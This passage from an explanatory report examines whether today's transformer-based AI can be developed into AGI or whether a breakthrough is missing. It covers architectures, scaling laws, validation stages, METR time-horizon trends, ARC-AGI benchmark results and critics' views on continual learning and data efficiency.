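# Routes to AGI: Whether Several Architectures Could Get There, and How Long a New One Takes to Prove

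## What counts as a new architecture, and what counts as testing one

In this report, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at or above human level. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems descend from a single neural network design, the transformer, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The companies behind the leading closed models mostly keep their designs secret, so much of what outsiders know about current designs comes from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

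Whether the transformer's descendants or something else will reach AGI involves three separate questions, and people often argue about one while answering another. The first is whether several designs could each get to AGI, or only one. The second is whether every route still needs a breakthrough, meaning an idea that nobody has had yet or made to work. The third is how long a new design takes to go from a paper to a convincing test at large scale. An answer to one leaves the others open. For example, someone might believe that today's designs suffice and that a dozen others would have done as well, or that a breakthrough is missing but large companies could test it quickly once it appeared. The missing idea, if there is one, might not be an architecture.

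### The plan and everything around it

A neural network's architecture is the fixed plan for which operations it applies, in what order, and how information passes between them. Training sets the parameters, or weights, which are the many numbers the plan leaves unspecified.

A finished model also depends on its training objective, the score that training is meant to improve. For a language model, this is usually how well it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). The model depends too on the data, the hardware and the training recipe, which includes the size of each adjustment to the weights and the optimizer, the rule that makes those adjustments. Vaswani and colleagues describe their architecture in one section of their paper and their training setup in another. They used 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs, eight Nvidia P100 chips and an optimizer called Adam, and could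 have changed any of these without changing the architecture.

A transformer is a stack of near-identical layers, and each layer has two main parts. Attention comes first: an operation in which each position in a text looks up and weighs information from other positions. From the list of numbers at each position, the layer computes a query (what this position is looking for), a key (what it offers for matching) and a value (what it passes on). It multiplies each query with the keys to get scores, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

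$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of a key, and softmax turns scores into weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Attention moves information between positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. In the 2017 model, this network expanded each position's 512 numbers to 2,048, set the negative ones to zero and shrank the result back to 512.

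A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and carries a memory of fixed size. The best known is the LSTM, or long short-term memory, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, built around gates that learn to open and close access to a stored memory. In the version that became standard, the memory $c_t$ at step $t$ is

$$c_t = f_t \, c_{t-1} + i_t \, \tilde{c}_t$$

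where $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new candidate content, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much new content to let in. With the forget gate at 1 and the input gate at 0, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out, the memory passes along unchanged forever.

Recurrent networks are attractive because their memory doesn't grow with the length of the text. In one configuration reported in *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a standard attention layer has to hold 512 mebibytes of keys and values after about 32,000 tokens, while a modern recurrent layer needs about one mebibyte. But a fixed memory forces recurrent networks to discard information, and they struggle to copy or recall exact passages from far back.

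The LSTM had another handicap, which shows that the line between architecture and hardware leaks. It has to finish one position before it can start the next. An attention layer handles all positions of a training text at once, which is the kind of work graphics chips do well. Part of the transformer's early advantage was therefore a good fit with the machines people already owned. (Newer recurrent layers use simpler gating that chips can also run in parallel.)

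Mixture of experts is a design in which each token goes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A small gating network scores the experts and picks a handful, then their outputs are added up, weighted by score. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* explains the idea using DeepSeek V3, an open-weight Chinese model in which each such layer has 256 experts and a token passes through nine. The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. In a transformer, mixture of experts replaces the feed-forward part of the layer and leaves attention unchanged. The design doesn't require a transformer, though. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) put a mixture of experts between two LSTM layers.

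### Three sizes of novelty

The phrase "a new architecture" covers changes of very different size, and a good deal of apparent disagreement comes from that alone.

The smallest kind of architectural change alters one component and leaves the rest of the model as it was. Grouped-query attention is a typical example. Transformers run several attention operations, called heads, in parallel, and in this variant several heads share one set of keys and values, which saves memory. Raschka compares DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, finds them surprisingly similar in structure, and calls several of the changes in between "minor refinements".

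Changing a model's backbone means replacing the main machinery that carries information between positions. Merrill and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI did this to the institute's transformer, Olmo 3, replacing three of every four attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet. The result is a hybrid model, which mixes attention and recurrent layers. It is still a language model that learns by predicting the next token, from much the same data.

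A new paradigm changes the architecture, training objective and data together. Sakana AI (2026), a Tokyo company whose technology chief co-invented the transformer, suggests that researchers who keep fixing the current approach should perhaps look for "other paradigms". It cites animals, which learn continuously, need far less data and explore out of curiosity. A better attention layer would not count as a new paradigm, and a hybrid probably wouldn't either.

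The claim that AI has had no new architecture since 2017 is false for components, which open-weight developers change in almost every release. The evidence on backbones is mixed. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* draws on a gallery of open-weight designs that had 138 entries in early December 2026. Of these, 32 contain some kind of recurrent layer, and only one, xLSTM 7B, has no attention. The gallery can't show whether there has been a new paradigm, because it includes only language models.

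Writers often switch between these sizes of "architecture" without saying so. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) introduces a critic's complaint about the industry's devotion to large language models by remarking that progress "doesn't mean the underlying architecture will lead us to human-like intelligence". The complaint is about a paradigm, but a reader who took the word literally might propose a hybrid, which would not answer it.

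Some designs are hard to place in these categories. A looped model runs some of its layers more than once with the same weights, so every layer can be an ordinary transformer layer while the order in which they run is new. It makes most sense to count looped models as backbone changes, because the order of operations is part of the architecture.

### Putting a number on "better"

To compare designs, researchers need a measure that works across sizes. The usual one is loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token, and a scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from a model's size, its training data or its computation. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 transformers and proposed this one, known as the Chinchilla law after the model they built with it:

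$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from its limited training data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

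Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, re-estimated the constants after noticing that the published values fitted the data badly. The original team's fitting software had stopped too early. The new estimates are 1.817 for $E$, 482 for $A$ and 2,085 for $B$, with exponents of 0.3478 for model size ($\alpha$) and 0.3658 for data ($\beta$).

For a model with one billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, which is close to the best balance for a fixed amount of computation, the formula gives a loss of 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356, or 2.53. This means the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 8 per cent, on a geometric average. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so making both the model and the data ten times larger raises the computation a hundredfold, from $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations to $1.2 \times 10^{22}$. The loss falls to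 2.13, and the average probability rises to about 12 per cent.

Those constants are specific to one family of transformers, one dataset and one training recipe. A new architecture has its own constants, and its value at large scale depends largely on whether it changes the exponents or only $A$ and $B$.

Differences in loss look tiny, so researchers often convert them into computation. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more computation the old method would need to match it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used the measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* to compare improvements made after a model's initial training. If a model with the improvement does as well as an unimproved one trained with five times the computation, the gain is 5. In the example above, a new architecture that used $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations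 and reached a loss of 2.45 instead of 2.53 would have a gain of about 2, so the 0.08 difference in loss would be equivalent to roughly doubling the training computation.

The number depends on the measure used, and it can also depend on scale. Merrill and colleagues' hybrid reached the transformer's loss on a sample of web text with 35 per cent fewer tokens, a gain of about 1.5, but matched its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 per cent fewer, a gain of almost 2. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) calculates the effect of scale for a change of recipe: following Hoffmann and colleagues' advice on dividing a computing budget between model size and data was worth a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and a factor of 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. Because a gain is incomplete without its scale, Gundlach, Fogelson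 and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, treat it as a function of computation, $f(C)$: the new method with budget $C/f(C)$ matches the old one with budget $C$. In their own tests on small transformers, most changes to a single component gave gains below 2.

### Five stages, and the trouble with "validated"

A new architecture can pass through five stages.

1. Proposal. Someone publishes the design in enough detail for others to build it.
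2. Small-scale test. Someone, usually the inventors, trains small models with it and reports how they do against a baseline.
3. Controlled comparison. Someone trains the new design and an established one with the same data, budget and tuning effort, so that the architecture is the only difference that matters.
4. Frontier run. A developer trains a model with the new design at frontier scale, meaning a size and a training computation close to those of the largest models of that year.
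5. Wide use. Several leading developers build their main models with it.

Large training runs can come before controlled comparisons. Developers had already trained hybrids on as many as 36 trillion tokens when Merrill and colleagues complained that there was still no controlled comparison at large scale and no consensus on whether the benefits justified the risk and effort.

When somebody calls an architecture "validated", they may mean that it has passed a controlled comparison or that it has survived a frontier run, and passing one test does not imply passing the other. Olmo Hybrid is a controlled comparison. The hybrid and its baseline have about seven billion parameters each and trained on up to six trillion tokens, with nearly the same recipe. The hybrid is slightly larger, and the team doubled one batch size late in training, but they call the comparison "largely clean" and back it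 with stricter ones at smaller sizes. If the hybrid does better, the architecture is the most likely cause. But this was not a frontier run. By the $6ND$ rule, it took about $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ operations, less than half of what DeepMind had used for its Gopher model in 2021.

One can extrapolate from smaller runs only with caution. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fits the Chinchilla formula to smaller runs and checks it against larger ones, and the predictions get worse as the gap in computation widens. Some of that error may cancel when the aim is only to find the better of two designs, but a developer about to commit a very large budget can't count on that.

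A frontier run, by contrast, tests an architecture at full scale but usually without a controlled comparison. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* lists Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active on each token, and with 69 recurrent-style layers and 24 attention layers. The model shows that a hybrid can work at that size, but not how a pure transformer would have done with the same data and budget. Developers seldom find out because, as Hoffmann and colleagues remark, it is usually feasible to train the largest models only once. Comparing the finished model with a competitor's helps little, since the data and training recipes also differ and are often poorly documented.

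A scientist who wants to know why a model is good will ask for the controlled comparison. A company deciding what to build next may care more about the frontier run, where a design can still fail because of faults that never appear at seven billion parameters. A statement about how long validation takes is similarly ambiguous unless it specifies which two stages mark the start and end.

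## The view that today's architecture can be developed into AGI

Some researchers and forecasters expect developers to reach AGI by continuing with what already works, through larger training runs, better training methods and a long series of modest changes to the transformer. They don't think it depends on any one new idea. The final system may no longer be a transformer in the 2017 sense, but the view assumes that competent teams already know how to look for each step towards it.

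### The record of capability

Much of the case rests on a trend line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and records how long the people take. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

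Here $t$ is the time a skilled person needs for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate drops as tasks get longer. If $\beta$ were 1, a model with a horizon of eight hours would complete 80 per cent of two-hour tasks and a third of 16-hour ones.

The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. If that growth continued, models would reach 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

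The doubling time seems more reliable than the individual time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if the people who tried the harder tasks were more skilled, a possible bias that remains untested.

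Doublings of the time horizon are also probably not equal steps. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take two minutes. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the two-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time a person needs. That gives mild support to extrapolating from today's horizons, but 2,000 hours is far beyond the data.

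Forecasters who use the trend have had trouble keeping up with it. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the guess already looked much too low. But METR had so few long tasks that the 95 per cent interval around that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's figure of 27 hours is close to the original guess, but it comes from different tasks, so it isn't a clean test of the forecast.

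The trend is good evidence that the industry's current way of working keeps producing better models. But because the leading designs are secret, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the transformer backbone, or even whether the newest models still have one.

### What Legg and Hassabis expect

Two co-founders of Google DeepMind gave short timelines for AGI in the autumn of 2026. On 25 November, Shane Legg put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, with 65 per cent as a provisional estimate, as Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for a system that can do the range of cognitive tasks an ordinary person can, a lower bar than expert performance. On a personal blog at the end of 2011, he had already given 2028 as the mean of his forecast for human-level AI. That forecast can't have depended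 on the transformer, which didn't exist yet.

Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, down from three to five earlier in 2026. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. One test he proposes is to train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity.

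Hassabis has said that AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs. His October remarks, as relayed by Kanchwala and 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), neither repeat nor withdraw that estimate. 24matins' *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (2026) adds that DeepMind still has several technical limits to overcome. 澎湃新闻 also recalls that in April Hassabis named computing power as the biggest bottleneck, which is consistent with the idea that nothing conceptual is missing. But his October line about "hard things, but not impossible things" was about curing cancer. His timeline alone doesn't make him a supporter of the no-breakthrough view, since someone can believe that an idea is missing and also expect it soon.

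In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions and found that company leaders, who gain from exciting forecasts, had been only slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that developments they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Superforecasters, AI experts and the general public had all expected slower progress than occurred.

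### A long run of small changes

Even if AGI ends up running on something that looks quite unlike today's transformer, it doesn't follow that anyone had a breakthrough. The difference may have built up gradually. Raschka's comparison of GPT-2 with recent open-weight models shows how far this has already gone. Here is GPT-2 beside DeepSeek V3:

| Part of the model | GPT-2 (2019) | DeepSeek V3 (2024) | What the change does |
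|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | A learned list of numbers for each position | Queries and keys rotated by an angle that depends on position | Makes matching depend on the distance between tokens |
| Attention | Full keys and values stored for every head | Keys and values compressed before storage | Saves memory |
| Feed-forward part | One network per layer | 256 experts in nearly every layer, nine of them active | Adds parameters with little extra computation per token |
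| Normalisation (rescaling numbers to keep training stable) | LayerNorm | RMSNorm | Simplifies the step and needs fewer trained parameters |

Other developers have changed other parts of the architecture, sometimes returning to earlier approaches. The original transformer normalised after each main part of a layer, while GPT-2 normalised before it. The Allen Institute's OLMo 2 returned to a version of the original approach, and Google's Gemma 3 normalises both before and after. Gemma 3 also restricts five of every six attention layers to the nearest 1,024 tokens, whereas Gemma 2 restricted every second layer to the nearest 4,096.

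None of these changes is a breakthrough, but combined with the recurrent layers of the hybrids and whatever comes after them, they may produce a model that has little in common with the 2017 design. That model would look like a new architecture beside the original, even though it would be hard to say which release introduced it.

Most of these changes made transformers more efficient, which weakens the case that they can be developed into AGI. Compressing keys and values saves memory, as does restricting attention to nearby tokens, which Gemma 3's developers say barely affects quality. Greater efficiency does improve ability up to a point, because it lets a developer train a larger model on the same budget. But if AGI requires an ability that a transformer can't have at any size, efficiency gains won't provide it.

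The claim that no single step was a breakthrough is also ambiguous, because any breakthrough can be divided into small steps if it is described in enough detail. The transformer's inventors assembled it largely from existing parts: attention dates from 2014, residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) from 2015 and layer normalisation from 2016. The distinction is useful only if one draws it in advance, by asking whether teams could find the next step through routine search or would have to wait for an idea. The record since 2017 shows that routine search is very good at making transformers cheaper and more stable, but it is less clear that it can find an ability nobody knows how to build.

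### New training, same backbone

Some of the largest recent gains in ability came from changes in training. The clearest public case is DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Raschka notes that it uses the same architecture as DeepSeek V3, released a month earlier. DeepSeek changed the training, mainly by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems, a program scores the answers, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

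Written reasoning also in effect gives a model a loop and a scratchpad, which the architecture itself lacks. DeepSeek V3 has 61 layers, so it can do only 61 layers of work in sequence to produce one token, which is too few for a problem that needs hundreds of dependent steps. When the model writes down an intermediate result, it can read that result back in at the first layer and continue, so a thousand tokens of reasoning give it up to 61,000 layers in sequence.

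This undercut at least one prominent argument that language models needed a redesign. In March 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in a talk at New York University that models which write one token at a time are doomed because their errors pile up. Suppose each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irretrievably off course. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens stays correct is then

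$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

With $e$ at one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 per cent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. Yet reasoning models often write that much, and on hard problems they tend to do better for it. The algebra is fine, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, and reinforcement learning rewards models for noticing their mistakes and going back. (LeCun has other reasons for wanting a different paradigm, which this doesn't touch.)

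When the ARC Prize launched in June 2024, its organisers declared that progress towards AGI had stalled and needed new ideas. This claim is harder to judge. François Chollet's contest uses grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o could solve about 5 per cent of them. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine advance and guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, which he could fairly count as the new idea he had asked for. OpenAI hasn't published o3's design, but DeepSeek R1, released a month later, suggests that the new idea didn't have to be a new architecture.

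Todd had made a prediction in the opposite direction in March 2025. He argued that four sources of progress, none of which is an architecture, would all keep working through 2028: pretraining (the initial next-token training), reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, and the software that lets a model act as an agent. By October 2026 all four were still working.

### Work that is hard to score

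Most of this evidence comes from tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning needs a score, so it works best where a program can mark the result. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that the speed-up might not extend to tasks that are harder to check. AI could improve quickly at one kind of task without improving at the other, and AGI would need to do both.

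METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers graded them and considered none useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

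Ordinary work inside AI companies also looks harder for agents than the benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's own researchers use agents. Citing that study, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents complete 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but fail 75 per cent of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models.

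Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reaches a harsher conclusion. He estimates from benchmark scores that the best models of September 2026 should have had a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 per cent reliability. That is 133 times OpenAI's central figure for its internal work, which implies that OpenAI's figure is about 12 minutes. The comparison is rough because Naam infers the 26.7 hours from a general index of capability, and the ratio falls to 33 when he compares the same models on both sides. He also considers the objection that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. Even so, only a very large correction would close the gap.

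Defenders of the trend can reply that models are still improving on tasks where they perform less well. Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 rate as "borderline above the bar" on METR's evaluation-design task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below" it. That is progress, but two verbal grades are too few to show a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

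Poor judgement in current models may be a problem with training rather than architecture. If models lag on judgement because nobody can score it automatically, a hybrid or looped model trained the same way would probably lag too, and a transformer might do well with a training method that solved this problem. The case against the architecture is stronger for abilities that time-horizon tasks don't measure. The main candidate is continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. A model in METR's tests starts each attempt with the same fixed weights, so even a perfect score would not show whether it could learn on the job.

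## The view that at least one breakthrough is missing

Other researchers think steady improvement won't be enough, because current systems lack an ability that nobody yet knows how to give them. They disagree about what that ability is, and therefore about how much of today's approach has to change.

### What each critic says is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, asks for the smallest change. He wants AI systems to use explicit symbols, meaning variables, rules and records that a program can manipulate exactly. A network that has learned multiplication from examples may make mistakes on unusually long numbers, while a program that contains the rule gets every case right. Marcus proposes combining neural networks with symbolic systems, an approach called neurosymbolic AI. This would change the architecture but could leave the neural network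 itself mostly unchanged.

Jerry Tworek wants new training methods as well as a new architecture. He helped build OpenAI's reasoning models and once thought large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece. He left OpenAI in January 2026 and founded Core Automation. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*, the company is working on learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and on architectures meant to scale better than transformers. His change of mind deserves some weight because he worked on large-scale reinforcement learning himself, although he now has a start-up to promote.

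Yann LeCun objects to the training objective. He thinks text records so little of the world that a system trained to predict it never properly learns how things move, break or respond. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes that a system should learn, largely from video and other sensory data, to predict what happens next, including the results of its own actions, and then use those predictions to plan. It should predict an abstract summary of a scene rather than exact pixels, because details such as the position of every leaf on a windy day are unpredictable and mostly irrelevant. The new objective and data would also need a new architecture, so LeCun is in effect asking for a new paradigm.

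Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the problem is poor generalization. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours, also does well, and will probably have the better career. Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first student. They have trained on a vast number of contest problems, but the skill carries over to other work surprisingly badly. He has said little publicly about how he would fix this, so outsiders can't tell how large a change he has in mind.

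François Chollet cares more about how efficiently a system learns to do something new than about what it can already do. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) wrote that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". Mike Knoop, his ARC Prize co-founder, blamed training. Sequoia Capital's *The New Ideas Needed for AGI* reports Knoop's view that a transformer can in principle represent long, exact chains of deduction, but that nobody has the learning algorithm to produce them. In a 2024 remark that Afifi-Sabet cited this October, Chollet said OpenAI had set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years.

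Llion Jones, Sakana AI's technology chief, and his colleagues call for the most sweeping change. They say that current systems state falsehoods confidently, falter in novel situations and use a lot of energy. Given how differently brains work, they think "it would be surprising if there were no more major breakthroughs left". They also warn that the first version of a new paradigm may look worse than what it replaces. Neural networks, for example, existed from the 1970s but started to beat the alternatives across many fields only in the mid-2010s.

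The brain shows that intelligence is possible with little energy and comparatively few words, so it is reasonable to look for a better method. But it doesn't show that a system that needs more of either would fall short of AGI.

### Learning on the job

Continual learning is the ability critics most often say is missing. When a deployed language model seems to learn during a conversation, its weights stay the same and only its input changes, because the input includes the conversation so far. Whatever it picked up is lost when the conversation ends, unless something has stored it.

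Let $s_t$ be everything a system keeps from one task to the next, whether in its weights or in files. Continual learning needs an update rule $U$ that turns each new experience $e_t$ into a better system:

$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, e_t)$$

The improvement has to last, help with related tasks and leave old abilities intact. The last condition is especially hard to meet by changing the weights. The same weights serve many skills, so training on one new subject tends to damage the others, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Researchers measure it by teaching a system $T$ tasks in sequence and then testing it again on the early ones:

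$$F = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(a_{T,j} - a_{j,j}\right)$$

Here $a_{i,j}$ is the score on task $j$ just after the system has learned task $i$. Suppose a system learns three tasks, and by the end its score on the first has dropped from 90 to 60 and its score on the second from 85 to 80. Then $F$ is −17.5 points. Developers can limit these drops by mixing new data with old in another large training run, but continual learning is supposed to make such retraining unnecessary.

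Current systems make do with memory outside the weights. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that two settings together tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played a puzzle game, and the other condensed the history when it grew too long. The agents in Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) save confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that they read later. Their weights don't change on the test games.

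For a task that takes hours, such notes are evidently a good substitute. But a job lasts for years, and much of what people learn on the job is hard to write down. ARC-AGI-3 measures performance within each game, so it can't show whether a system that has played 50 games is any better at the next one. The claim that current systems lack continual learning therefore still stands, but the assumption that a system can't adapt at all while its weights are fixed has weakened.

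### Learning from less

Data efficiency is how much a learner achieves with a given amount of data. To compare two learners, one can pick a level of performance $p$ and ask how much data each needs to reach it:

$$g_D = \frac{D_{\text{old}}(p)}{D_{\text{new}}(p)}$$

This is the compute-equivalent gain's counterpart for data. The Allen Institute's hybrid had a gain of about 1.5 over its transformer. People seem to have a far larger advantage. A child hears about 100 million words by the age of 13. One large hybrid was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which is about 27 trillion words, or 270,000 times as many as the child hears. Closing that gap would take 29 successive improvements as big as the Allen Institute hybrid's.

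The comparison is loose, since the model ends up knowing far more facts than the child, and words are only a small part of what a child takes in. LeCun points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At roughly two megabytes a second through the optic nerves, that comes to about $10^{14}$ bytes, similar to all the text used to train a large language model. If those bytes are what matters, children mainly have better data, and LeCun's diagnosis looks right. But what a child sees often changes little from one second to the next. If most of the bytes are redundant, the child's advantage lies in how it learns, which is closer to Sutskever's diagnosis.

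There is some evidence that transformers don't have to be as wasteful as language models are. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only about 1,000 grid puzzles, which took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. It solved 44 per cent of the test puzzles in the original ARC contest, far more than GPT-4o, which was trained on much of the internet. But the model can't do anything else, and it scored only 7 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

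These figures concern learning from scratch. A model that needed trillions of tokens to train may then need only three examples of a new puzzle to learn it. Chollet designed his benchmarks to measure this second kind of efficiency.

### What happened to ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it, and the score takes into account how many actions the player needs compared with people. That spring, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each scored less than half a per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a nearly perfect score, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) gives the December standings in *ARC Prize 2026*.

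| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

The harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. News reports first compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 per cent on that same harness, which is still an enormous jump.

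Memory made a surprisingly large difference. Under the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5 and 62.7 per cent, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed it. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. NVIDIA (2026) had already raised Claude Opus 5's score from about 30 to 100 per cent by building an agent system around it.

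With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after models learned to finish the games.

This seriously weakens Chollet's 2025 position that models couldn't work out unfamiliar problems efficiently. His foundation built a test of exactly that, and within six months a model had beaten the typical person at it. The foundation still doesn't call Astra AGI, and Knoop says the evidence for that is lacking. They aren't moving the goalposts, because before any model had solved the games, Lukas Donkers, one of their developers, told Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that a perfect score wouldn't mean AGI. But Donkers added that as long as the benchmark was unsolved, one could be very confident that AGI hadn't arrived, and that reason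 for confidence no longer holds.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thinks AGI may already be here, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that it is. If they're right, no breakthrough is missing. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether Astra's jump took a breakthrough, because the company hasn't said how the model works. The open entries are more informative. On ARC-AGI-2, which uses still puzzles rather than games, the winning score rose from 24 per cent in 2025 to 91.25 per cent in 2026. Frieder's system, built on an open-source Qwen language model, reached 87 per cent on the public leaderboard for those puzzles and 76 per cent on the one for the games. Frieder credits many complementary choices in design and training rather than any single component, which is what we should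 expect if routine search is enough. AGI may still need new ideas, as ARC Prize (2025) maintained in December 2025, but progress on this benchmark apparently didn't.

The games don't test how systems handle changing rules, chance, or the lack of a definite goal. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, to test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

### Symbols, world models and generalization

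While playing, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for tracking objects and planning moves, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2". Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" to see an OpenAI product build symbolic models of the world, though he thinks the key question is how robust this ability is.

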